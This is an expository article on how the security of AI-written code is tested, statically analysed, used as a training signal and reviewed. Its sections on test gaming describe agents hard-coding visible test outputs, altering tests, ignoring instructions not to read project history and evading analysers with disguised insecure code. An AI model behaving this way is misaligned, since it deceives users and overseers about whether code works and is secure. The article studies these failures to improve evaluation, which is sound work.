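Wu and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures occur because models still lack knowledge of secure coding. That may be true for some flaws, but Kabanov found cases where a model planned the right defence but left it out of the code. Lagonsin reports that making models list the likely attacks before coding raised the share of working, secure answers to between 43% and 49%. Asking them to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

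### What a passed security test leaves open

Failing a security test is strong evidence that code has a vulnerability, because the attack worked, but passing shows only that the code resisted that particular attack.

Liang and colleagues measured this difference by dividing tests into two sets with different kinds of attack. Models could see one set or get feedback from it, while the other stayed hidden. Depending on the method, 5.6% to 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed at least one hidden test. One program that checked web addresses passed all the visible tests but failed hidden ones that disguised the address with encoded characters or a username before the site's name.

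Yu and colleagues found the same problem when they wrote three variants of the attack for each of 40 tasks. The new attacks broke 7.3% of the code that had resisted the original attack.

Few benchmarks run many attacks against the code. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that BaxBench runs one to four security tests per scenario and covers 13 types of weakness. In two scenarios, the security tests never produce a result, so even perfect code can't count as secure. The functional tests can also reject good code, because some use values that the task doesn't mention and that violate security requirements.

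Tests can still help a model fix its work. Liang and colleagues ran programs against the visible tests and reported any failures to the model, allowing two revisions. With one version of this method, 80 programs that had failed hidden tests passed them all after revision, and no program that had already passed was broken. But in 55 attempts by one model, the first program passed every visible test, so the model received no feedback and made no changes. Five of those programs failed hidden tests.

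Models can write the tests, but their tests may be wrong. In Al Mamun and Uddin's system, one AI agent writes a functional test and a security test before another writes the code. Across five models, these tests prompted 291 repairs that the system kept. The benchmark's own tests showed that 71 of the repairs turned a failing program into a working, secure one, while 11 broke a program that had been fine. In one of the 11, the AI-written test wrongly required a folder's own name to appear in the list of its contents, so the model added a fake entry. Most of the 71 successes got broken code to work, and only 10 repairs improved security without also fixing a functional problem.

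### Tests that don't observe the attack

Some security tests don't check whether the attack did any harm. Wu and colleagues found an example in SALLM, an older benchmark. The test is meant to check whether a program protects a file from deletion, but it checks for the right error message and not whether the file is still there. A program could delete the file, print the message and pass.

AI judges can introduce a similar error. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reports that in two tasks from another benchmark, DualGauge, the code never ran during the test, but the AI judge read it and marked every security test as passed.

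### Code written to pass the tests

A model that can see the tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem. In the certificate example, an agent with access to the forged certificate could write code that rejects only that certificate. The code would pass both tests but accept any other forgery.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests can mislead on 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. Agents could see tests for individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, with gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code. The gaps were widest on the largest programs. One agent, asked for a compiler, produced a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test inputs to their expected outputs.

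Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing what the user wanted. That term fits the fake compiler, but many other failures may be honest mistakes. Building features that work separately is easier than getting them to work together, and weaker models had larger gaps. The danger for the user is similar either way, because the test report looks good but the program doesn't work.

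*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other tricks, including changing the tests and writing code that behaves differently when it detects a test's file names. Stronger models may be better at finding loopholes. Rajan asked two Claude models to write wrong fixes that would still pass the tests for 49 real bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one for 22.4% of the bugs, and Sonnet 5.5 for an average of 57.8%.

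Hiding the tests prevents some of this, but a model may still find or remember the answer. The security company Endor Labs, which runs a ranking based on SusVibes, found in *Is AI Coding Safe?* that agents often read a project's change history after being told not to. Its later check, in *Recall, Not Reasoning*, found that the most common confirmed form of cheating was recalling the answer from training. A model that remembers a published repair will score well without showing that it could secure new code. Memory can also lower a score, as it did when models reproduced old vulnerabilities in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

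### Code that won't run and rules nobody wrote down

Testers can only attack code that runs. A Stack Overflow snippet is usually a fragment, so someone has to write the rest of the program first. For the certificate example, they have to write a program that uses the trust manager and set up two servers with their certificates. Hamer and colleagues had to leave most Stack Overflow answers out of their comparison for a similar reason.

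Even complete projects can be hard to run once they are old. Yu and colleagues began with 236 vulnerabilities that looked reproducible and could use only 144. They dropped 41 because the old version wouldn't build and 30 because the known attack didn't work in their setup. Rebuilding one old project took several hours of work. Tests may therefore be least practical for old copied code, which is also the code most likely to lack warnings and corrections.

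Some rules are hard to test because nobody has stated them. OpenEMR, a medical records program, once let any logged-in user amend a patient's record. Yu and colleagues asked models to write the missing code from a single file. Neither the request nor the file revealed the required permission, which appeared only in another part of the program, and none of the 18 attempts was secure. Even when the researchers supplied the permission rule, only 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, and another four checked the permission after the program had processed the change.

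The researchers could test for this flaw because OpenEMR's developers had already found and fixed it, and the fix showed the rule for who may change a record. In a new program, someone has to set that rule before anyone can write a test for it.

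## Static analysis as a check and as a training signal

A static analyser examines code without running it, so it can check many fragments and old projects that testers can't get to run. But it has to work out from the text what the program might do, and it can find only the kinds of mistake that somebody has written a rule for.

### Pattern rules and taint tracking

The simplest rules describe suspicious code. Flawfinder, a free tool for C and C++, looks for calls to functions that have often caused vulnerabilities, such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that there is room for it. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, note that this kind of search works even on code that doesn't compile.

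A simple rule also catches the certificate example by reporting any method named `checkServerTrusted` with an empty body. A programmer could accidentally defeat this rule by adding a logging statement. A better rule reports any `checkServerTrusted` method that can never throw an exception.

Pattern rules struggle with flaws that depend on where data came from. This Java code looks up a customer's orders on a website:

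```java
String name = request.getParameter("name");
String sql = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'";
ResultSet rows = db.createStatement().executeQuery(sql);
```

The first line reads a name the visitor typed, the second puts it into a database query, and the third runs the query. If the visitor types `Ann`, the database returns Ann's orders. Typing `x' OR '1'='1` instead changes the condition to `customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row, so the database returns everyone's orders. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the query.

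Taint tracking finds such flaws by following untrusted data through the program. The analyser comes with a list of sources, where untrusted data enters, and a list of sinks, where such data is dangerous. It handles the example in three steps:

1. `getParameter` is a source, so the analyser marks `name` as tainted.
2. The program builds `sql` from `name`, so the analyser marks `sql` as tainted too.
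3. `executeQuery` is a sink, and `sql` reaches it, so the analyser issues a warning.

The safe version uses a placeholder:

```java
PreparedStatement query = db.prepareStatement(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?");
query.setString(1, name);
ResultSet rows = query.executeQuery();
```

The database now receives the query and the name separately, and treats `x' OR '1'='1` as just a name. The tainted data goes only to `setString`, which isn't a sink, so the analyzer gives no warning.

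A false alarm is a warning about code that doesn't have the flaw. If the programmer had kept the first version but rejected any name not on a fixed list of customers, the code would be safe, but an analyser that didn't recognise the check would still flag it. A miss is a flaw the analyser fails to report. If the program saved the name to a file and another part read it back a week later, the analyser might fail to trace where it came from. No analyser can be right about every possible program, so its makers have to decide which kind of error to risk more often.

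### Permissions that the code doesn't mention

Some flaws leave nothing for a general rule to find:

```java
Invoice showInvoice(User user, long id) {
    return invoices.find(id);
}
```

Code that lets any logged-in user read any invoice by entering its number would be a serious vulnerability in an online shop, because customers could read each other's invoices. The same code would be fine in a program for a company's accounts department, where everyone is allowed to see every invoice. A general static analysis rule therefore has to flag both programs or neither.

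The shop can write its own rule, for example that every call to `invoices.find` must come after a call to `mayRead(user, id)`. An analyser can then check the whole program for violations, including code that an assistant adds later. But somebody has to notice that the shop needs the rule, and the analyser can't check whether `mayRead` grants permission to the right people.

*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that most follow data flow and look for well-known flaws such as SQL injection. It lists insecure design among the neglected areas. Only 29 of the analysers (11.8%) were reported to have found a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. Some of the others may have found one that nobody tried to exploit, so this figure doesn't measure how many analysers work.

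### Why most warnings can be false

Even a good analyser will produce mostly false alarms if the flaws are rare enough. The programs that Lipp and colleagues studied have 55,203 functions and 192 known vulnerabilities. If each vulnerability is in a different function, a tool that flags 80% of the vulnerable functions and only 5% of the others would flag about 154 vulnerable functions and 2,750 others.

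| | Functions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 192 | 154 |
| Not vulnerable | 55,011 | 2,751 |

Only 154 of the 2,905 warnings, about 5%, would be correct. If the tool wrongly flagged just 1% of the other functions, 22% of its warnings would be correct, and reviewers would still waste a lot of time reading the rest.

If the same tool, with its original error rates, checked the Java answers from Stack Overflow, 45% of which Fischer and colleagues judged insecure, about 93% of its warnings would be correct. A tool's record on a collection full of vulnerable code is therefore a poor guide to what share of its warnings will be correct in an ordinary project.

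This helps explain why programmers ignore analysers. *An Empirical Study of Rule-Based and Learning-Based Approaches* (2021) lists the reasons earlier studies found: too many warnings, unhelpful messages, and tools that are hard to adapt to a project. A programmer who finds one real flaw in twenty warnings may not read the next twenty carefully.

### How well analysers do on real code

Toolmakers and researchers often test static analysers on artificial bugs, which are easier to find than real ones. Meta's analyser Infer caught 79% of the flaws in one well-known artificial collection. Lipp and colleagues ran Infer and five other C analysers on a collection of 192 real vulnerabilities. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of them, and no single tool found more than 53%, even under the most lenient way of counting.

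Combining several tools reduced the miss rate to between 30% and 69%, but increased the share of flagged functions by about 15 percentage points. In a collection of this size, that is roughly 8,300 more functions to read.

Those tools are from 2020 or earlier, and newer ones have not solved the problem. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, tested versions of CodeQL and Infer released between 2021 and 2026, and a recent version of Semgrep, on 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed cases from C and C++ projects. They counted warnings in the files that each security fix changed. A useful analyser should give more warnings before the fix than after it.

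None of the tools reliably gave more warnings for vulnerable code than for fixed code. For a vulnerable case and a fixed case picked at random, the chance that the vulnerable one had more warnings was between 49.5% and 52.6%, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give 50%. Newer versions of CodeQL flagged more of the vulnerable cases, but the share of fixed cases they flagged rose by almost as much.

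In one case from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, CodeQL gave the same warning about a possible overflow before and after the vulnerability was fixed. The fix dealt with an empty header and didn't change the line CodeQL had flagged, so the first warning was a coincidence, though it would normally count as a success. Tang and colleagues found many such coincidences when they looked at the cases where a tool's score had dropped most. Only 6 of the 39 CodeQL warnings and 2 of the 620 Infer warnings they examined were on a line that the fix had changed.

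The number of warnings was almost useless for telling whether the known vulnerability was still there. Some of the other warnings may still have been correct, because a file can contain a second vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet, and a warning about it would appear both before and after the known one was fixed.

A clean report can also mean that the analyser didn't check the code properly. Semgrep reported success on every run, but 79% of the cases had messages about code it couldn't parse or rules that timed out. A developer who sees only "no findings" would not know that part of the check had failed.

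### Veracode's tests of AI-written code

Analysers can check thousands of programs with little effort, which makes them attractive for comparing AI models. The best-known comparison comes from Veracode, an American company that sells code scanning. It began publishing results in July 2025 and uses its own analyser to assess the code.

In the method described in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model gets an unfinished function and a comment explaining what the function should do. The 80 tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses, with five tasks for each combination. The weaknesses are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting (an attacker gets their own script into a web page) and log injection (an attacker puts false entries into a program's log). Every task has a secure and an insecure solution, and the instructions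 don't mention security.

The average pass rate was 55% in the first report and 56% a year later in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). It rose to 62% in October 2026. Vonk (2026) looked at where the gain came from in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.

| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate, as published | 55% | 56% | 62% |
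| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Average of the four weaknesses (derived) | 49% | 49% | 50% |

The published averages don't match the rows below them. Each weakness has 20 of the 80 tasks, so the average of the four pass rates should equal the overall pass rate, but that average is 6 to 12 points lower. Vonk noticed the mismatch in the October results, but it was already in the table's spring results. The summer figures have a second inconsistency. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (Veracode, 2026) reports averages of 51% for models built for coding and 52% for general-purpose models, so the two groups can't average 56% together.

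One possible explanation is that the published averages cover only the newest models, while the breakdowns also include older ones. Vonk found that the 62% equals the average of the 18 models in the October ranking. If this explanation is right, the rise from 56% to 62% comes from comparing 11 models with 18 mostly different ones, and it is hard to tell from either set of figures how much models have improved.

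The best score has barely moved in a year. Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini, and a year later, in October, Veracode (2026) reported 73% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol on the same kind of test. One task out of 80 is worth 1.25 points, so the difference is less than one task. Veracode (2026) nevertheless called 73% a record and gave the previous high as 68%.

Veracode sells code scanners, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a high failure rate. That doesn't make the results wrong, but the company also supplies the analyser used to find the flaws. As in the experiment where Liu and colleagues asked developers to pick the more secure code, a "flaw" here is whatever an analyser flags. The very low scores for cross-site scripting and log injection may partly reflect false alarms. A function that puts text into a web page is dangerous only when the text comes from an untrusted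 person and no other part of the program has cleaned it, and a scanner that sees only the function can't tell whether that is the case.

Veracode argues instead that today's models can't follow data through a program well enough to avoid these flaws. That may be part of the reason, but the coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested could usually spot the vulnerabilities in their own code when asked to look.

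Veracode's tasks are also much easier to pass than tasks in which researchers attack a running program. Each is a single function with one expected weakness, and Veracode reports whether the code has valid syntax but not whether it works, so a function that did nothing could pass. On the other hand, the company tested models without the tools that let a coding agent check its own work. The 62% therefore can't be compared with the joint pass rates of about 25% in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, and it is not an estimate of how much AI-written code in use is secure.

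### Training on what an analyser finds

An analyser that can score finished models can also supply training data. The simplest use is to delete flagged examples from the training text, as Improta and colleagues did. ProSec pairs a flagged program with a repaired version and trains the model to prefer the repair. PurpCode, in its second stage, rewards the model during training whenever a check finds nothing wrong.

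*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* explains why ordinary analysers are awkward to use in reinforcement learning. They cover a fixed set of weaknesses and languages, many need code that compiles, and the thorough ones are too slow to check the thousands of programs a model writes in each round. The researchers therefore trained an AI model with 8 billion parameters on collections of real vulnerabilities to do the checking, and specified which type of weakness it should look for in each program.

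On average, this detector caught 81% of the vulnerable samples, but only 59% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. If half of the samples were vulnerable, it must also have flagged about 56% of the secure ones. A reward for passing the detector would then go to about 44% of secure programs and 19% of vulnerable ones. Such a reward is often wrong about a single program, but over thousands of programs it still favours secure code.

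The researchers compared their method, SecCoderX, with ProSec and with SafeCoder, an older method that trains on secure and insecure examples. They used two benchmarks. CyberSecEval searches the code for insecure patterns, much as an analyser does, while CWEval runs the code and tests it. The table shows the results for one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Training | CyberSecEval: no flaw found | CyberSecEval: function | CWEval: function | CWEval: working and secure | Secure share of working code in CWEval (derived) |
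|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 54.3% | 60.2% | 32.9% | 55% |
| ProSec | 69.3% | 25.7% | 48.6% | 25.0% | 51% |
| SafeCoder | 67.9% | 39.4% | 41.3% | 16.0% | 39% |
| SecCoderX | 69.4% | 56.5% | 56.1% | 34.3% | 61% |

All three methods look successful in the first column, but ProSec and SafeCoder made the model worse under CWEval's tests. Much of the decline was in whether the programs worked. In the last column, the share of working programs that were secure fell slightly with ProSec and a lot with SafeCoder, which suggests that the security gain didn't carry over either.

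ProSec and SafeCoder again raised the CyberSecEval security score and lowered the CWEval result for both of the other models in the study. SecCoderX did better, but its gains under CWEval were small, and with CodeLlama-7B the share of working, secure code fell from 19.0% to 18.1%.

These comparisons come from the SecCoderX paper, and SecCoderX looks better if the other methods do badly. The ProSec paper reported no significant loss of general usefulness. CyberSecEval's function scores are also less reliable than CWEval's, because another AI model judged whether the code did what the task asked. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Still, anyone using only a pattern-based judge would have concluded that ProSec and SafeCoder made this model's code safer without making it less secure elsewhere, and the tests don't support that.

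The researchers also removed parts of the SecCoderX reward to measure each one's effect. Without the reward for secure code, the average security score fell by 6.0 points and the function score rose by 3.4. Without the reward for keeping the original program's structure, security rose by 2.0 points and function fell by 5.6. Even the most successful of the three methods therefore involved a trade-off between security and function.

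### How a model could satisfy the analyser and stay insecure

A model can learn to exploit an analyser's gaps without understanding the analyser. During training it makes many attempts, some of which happen to contain a flaw in a form the analyser misses. Those attempts earn the reward, so the model produces more like them.

The better rule for the certificate example reports any `checkServerTrusted` that can never throw an exception. This version gets past it:

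```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] c, String t)
        throws CertificateException {
    if (c.length == 0) throw new CertificateException("No certificate");
}
```

The method throws an exception if the server sends no certificate. An attacker's server will send a forged one, and the method will accept it, as the empty version did. The method also looks more careful than the empty version, which might reassure a person reading the code.

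Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at the certificate repair: 60 are safe, 35 have the empty method and 5 have this disguised version. The analyser rejects only the 35. As in the earlier example of training on passing code, assume that 80% of the safe repairs and 95% of the unsafe ones pass the functional test. If the model trains on whatever passes both checks, about 9% of that code is disguised, up from 5% of the original attempts. If the model then reproduces the mix it last trained on, each further round multiplies the odds of disguised code by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. After ten rounds, about a third of its repairs will be disguised, and the analyser will have issued no warnings after the first round.

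There are easier ways to silence an analyser. Many tools let a programmer switch off the warnings for a line by adding a comment, so a model could earn the reward by adding one. It could also pass tainted data through a route the tool doesn't follow, or leave out the feature that caused the warning. SecCoderX's check on program length discourages leaving out features.

None of these studies shows a model learning to disguise vulnerabilities in this way. We would expect poor CWEval results like those for ProSec and SafeCoder if it happened, but also if the models had simply become worse at programming. Someone would have to read the code that passed the analyser but failed the tests to tell the two apart.

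Developers can make the problem easier to notice by evaluating the trained model with a check that wasn't used in training. A second analyser helps less than they might expect, because many analysers look for the same well-known patterns and could miss the same disguised flaw. The forged-certificate test would catch this flaw because it depends on what the program does with the certificate, not on how the method is written.

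## Expert review by people and by AI

An expert reviewer can find flaws that no existing test or analyser rule covers. For example, someone who knew the certificate attack would recognise the empty trust manager even when it was disguised.

### What makes a review expert

A security judgement is expert if the reviewer knows how attacks work, has time to follow what the code does, and is looking for security problems. A Stack Overflow voter may meet none of these conditions. The developers in Liu and colleagues' experiment had time and were looking for security problems, but still saw no difference between most of the secure and insecure samples, probably because they didn't know enough about how attacks work.

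Maintainers who merge a change may know enough to judge its security, but they are deciding whether the project wants it, which also depends on whether it is useful, fits the project's style and will be easy to maintain. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by di Biase and colleagues of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. Many changes pose no security risk, so a low share doesn't necessarily indicate neglect. The paper also cites a study of more than three thousand open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. But a merge alone doesn't show whether anyone considered security.

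### How well people find known flaws

Even reviewers who are looking for vulnerabilities miss many of them. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have done well just by flagging more code.

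Braz and colleagues ran two online experiments to find out how much reviewers' findings depend on what they are looking for. In the first, 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a Java change to a program for managing employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the change allowed SQL injection. For the other 66, it accepted a negative number that gave the user an unfair benefit. The researchers didn't mention security until after the first review, when they warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let them look again.

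In the second experiment, from *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 participants reviewed a 160-line code change for registering users on a website. The code stored passwords as MD5 hashes, and if a database query failed, it wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file. One group of 33 got no instruction about security, and the other 117 participants were told to look for security problems.

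| Flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found with a warning or instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 81% |
| Negative number (2021) | 21% | 32% |
| Password in a log file (2022) | 3% | 46% |
| Passwords stored with MD5 (2022) | 21% | 62% |

The 2021 figures in the last column include people who had already found the flaw in their first review, while the 2022 figures compare different people.

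Counting both flaws together, reviewers in the second experiment found 12% of them without the instruction and 54% with it, about four and a half times as many. Braz and colleagues write that detection became "eight times" more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

Of the 117 people who got the instruction, 35 also got a checklist of 22 security questions and 41 got a shorter one written for this change. Both checklists had questions pointing to the two flaws, but the people who used them did not find significantly more flaws than those who only had the instruction.

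Reviewers who are asked about security still need to know what vulnerabilities look like. In the first experiment, 45 of the 66 people whose code contained the negative-number flaw never found it, even after the warning. Some mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also put in the code, for the vulnerability. In the second, the only person who noticed the logged password without being asked about security worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this mistake. Time probably matters too, since people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password.

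Two security engineers who piloted the second experiment found both flaws before reading the checklist. That is encouraging, but two people are too few to estimate how often specialists find such flaws.

A project can use several reviewers, but this quickly gets expensive. If each had a 46% chance of noticing the logged password, independently of the others, the project would need four for a better than 90% chance that at least one noticed it. The real number could be higher, because reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites the need for several reviewers as a reason manual review can be impractical.

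### What happens after a merge

Projects now also have to review changes written by coding agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. Five coding agents wrote 33,596 of them, and people wrote the rest. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Kraishan looked for signs that the projects had reverted (undone) merged changes within 90 days.

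| Author | Merged (derived) | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, and in opposite directions. Merged code from agents did not need more follow-up work per changed line than human code. Claude Code's changes had a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people, but nearly all of that difference is due to its changes being almost ten times as long.

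The revert rates are rough estimates. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages attached to later changes to the same file, so some may have undone different work. The human changes came from only 810 of the 2,807 projects, and people may have given some agents easier tasks than others.

The study also searched the added code for suspicious patterns, such as hard-coded passwords. It found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code had the highest rate, at 9.5%, perhaps because longer changes have more room for such patterns. The search included unmerged changes, so it doesn't show how many flaws got past the maintainers. It also couldn't detect a missing permission check or confirm that an attacker could exploit what it found.

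These results are reassuring about ordinary maintenance but provide little evidence about security. People usually revert a change because they have noticed a problem, and 90 days is a short time to notice a vulnerability. In Jallow and colleagues' study of copied code, the first warning typically came more than two years after the copying.

Some of the merges may have involved hardly any review. Maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, but only 5.4% of its pull requests have review records. People may have read the code without leaving a record, but a company that used merges as a training signal couldn't assume that a merged change had been reviewed carefully.

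### The first AI reviewers

To help people rate AI-written code, OpenAI researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to write comments pointing out problems in the code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On code with naturally occurring mistakes by AI models, people preferred its comments to human reviewers' comments in 63% of cases. This preference is itself a form of human approval, but the researchers also found that the models caught more bugs than the people they paid to review code.

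The critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as "flawless". Most of those examples weren't code, but they show how mistakes that raters miss can end up in a model's training data.

The critic models also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead the people they were meant to help. Teams of a person and a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. The study covered bugs in general, so it doesn't show how well CriticGPT finds vulnerabilities.

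### The PHP audits

By 2026, AI models could help find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in some of the world's most widely used software. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI found the problem before attackers did, but the maintainers' account is more complicated.

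The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the first flaw involved PHP's limit on how much memory a request can use. If a request reached the limit while PHP was setting up certain internal data, PHP stopped partway and later treated the unfinished data as valid, which corrupted its memory. An attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in. Ordinary visitors would almost never trigger this sequence by accident, so decades of successful use were poor evidence that PHP was safe.

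A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of this problem in 2024, while fixing something an outside audit had found. The security team suspected an attack might be possible but couldn't find one. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other software, and work stalled repeatedly.

In July 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than two weeks later, on 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a way to run code on a PHP server by exploiting a flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same flaw that day, and the PHP Foundation's security staff immediately made fixing it their top priority. On 24 August, the security company Wiz reported more ways to exploit it.

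*AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) presents the discovery as proof that AI can find critical flaws that people missed for decades. For the memory-limit flaw, though, AI's clearest contribution was helping to show that a weakness someone had already noticed was dangerous. The Wiz researchers write in *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari et al., 2026) that an attack required combining several flaws and adapting to each server's memory layout through repeated testing. With AI models, they could develop working attacks on several web applications within hours.

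This kind of help matters because a working attack is much harder to dismiss than a warning. The PHP team had known about the weakness for two years, but without a known attack, it competed for attention with problems that had a clear impact. The audits don't show what share of vulnerabilities AI reviewers find, because nobody knows how many they missed. Security specialists also directed the work, so the results don't show what a model would find for a programmer who just asks whether code is safe.

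### False alarms and reviewers' time

AI has made security reports easy to write, but checking them still takes skilled people a lot of time. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and mid-October. Over the same period it closed 106 reports, about one a day, that described something other than a vulnerability, repeated an earlier report or could not be reproduced. The 106 include some reports from people and some duplicate reports of real problems, so they can't be used to calculate AI's false alarm rate.

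The PHP team spends as long ruling out a false report as confirming a real one. The team uses an OpenAI system to help test reports and group those with the same cause, but a person still reads each report, tries to reproduce the problem and decides. Even reports that don't describe a vulnerability can lead to useful improvements. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, explains that the PHP Foundation brought in another developer to handle them.

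Automatic review tools have the same trade-off as static analysers between missing flaws and raising false alarms. DeepSource, which sells such a tool, compared it with competitors' tools on 82 pieces of vulnerable code and 83 repaired versions. The counts for the two competitors are calculated from the percentages DeepSource published.

| Tool | Vulnerable samples found | Repaired samples flagged |
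|---|---|---|
| DeepSource | 60 of 82 (73%) | 0 of 83 |
| Cursor Bugbot | 72 of 82 (88%) | 25 of 83 (30%) |
| CodeRabbit | 18 of 82 (22%) | 0 of 83 |

The company has an interest in coming first in its own test. The sample is also too small to show that a tool never raises false alarms. A tool that wrongly flagged 3.5% of safe code would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 83 repaired samples. If 10 of a project's next 1,000 changes were vulnerable, such a tool would find about 7 of them and raise about 35 false alarms.

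A tool that flagged 30% of safe changes would raise almost 300 false alarms. Ordinary changes would probably cause fewer than these repaired samples, which closely resemble vulnerable code. But even a modest number can use up the time of the few people able to check them.

Coding agents add to reviewers' workload. In Kraishan's data, pull requests from Copilot had an average of 3.6 human reviews, and those from Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first. Kraishan concludes that human attention is becoming the bottleneck and calls for research on which changes reviewers should read first. A project could start with changes to logins, permissions, encryption and the handling of uploaded files, where a mistake is most likely to be dangerous.

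### Why a model can find a flaw it has just written

The coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested identified about 70% of their own vulnerabilities when asked to review their code. One likely reason is that a review request directs the model's attention to what could go wrong rather than to making a feature work. The human reviewers in Braz and colleagues' second experiment also did much better when told to look for security problems, although the code was the same.

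Reviewing code can also be easier than writing it. Whoever writes a web service has to make hundreds of choices, any of which could introduce a vulnerability. The reviewer can examine those choices one at a time and needs only one successful attack to show that the code is insecure. Training may widen the gap between a model's reviewing and writing abilities if the model is rewarded for working features when it writes code and for finding problems when it reviews code.

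A second model could review code better than the model that wrote it, but only if it finds flaws the first one misses. Suppose an agent writes 100 vulnerable changes and finds 70 of them in its own review. A second model might also find 70% of vulnerabilities overall. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it would find about 21 of the remaining 30. If both models tend to miss the same flaws, it might find only 6. A third model with a lower overall detection rate could then be more useful than the second if it found 15 of those 30.

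The Last Secure Code Benchmark gives some reason to expect that using different models would help with review. Its six models together secured many more tasks than the best one did alone. But the benchmark tested the models on writing code rather than reviewing it, and on some tasks they all left out the same safeguard.

A direct test of whether a model should review its own code would have two models each write code and then review both sets, with some secure programs mixed in. Researchers would need to compare the reviewers at the same false alarm rate, because a model that called everything vulnerable would find every flaw. If each model found more flaws in the other's code than in its own, and the two sets were equally difficult to review, that would favour using a different model as the reviewer.

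### Who checks the reviewer

A reviewer can be wrong and still sound convincing. An AI reviewer might describe an imaginary attack in detail, or explain at length why an empty trust manager is safe on an internal network. A person who can't judge the argument may approve it for the same reasons people approve insecure code.

The PHP team responds by asking for evidence it can test. Daubois asks people to send the smallest program that causes the problem and to explain what an attacker would gain from it. If the problem doesn't occur when the team runs the program, the report fails even if the explanation is well written.

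A review that finds nothing is harder to check, because there is no attack to reproduce. Maintainers can test the reviewer with known flaws, as Braz and colleagues did. If the reviewer finds only four of ten flaws deliberately added to the code, the maintainers know not to rely on a clean report. Even a reviewer that finds all ten may miss other kinds of flaws.

Fixes need checking too. Tzadik and colleagues wrote in October that PHP's patch for PHP2Shell fixed the root cause and removed every variant. Specialists from several companies had worked on the discovery and checked the patch. Less than a month later, PHP released fixes for seven more critical vulnerabilities. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of the problems was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

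### When the flaw is an unstated rule

Specialist review is most valuable when the code alone can't show whether something is a flaw, as with the `showInvoice` method in the previous section, which lets any logged-in user read any invoice. A model can flag the missing permission check, but it can't determine who should be allowed to see an invoice unless someone has provided or documented the rule.

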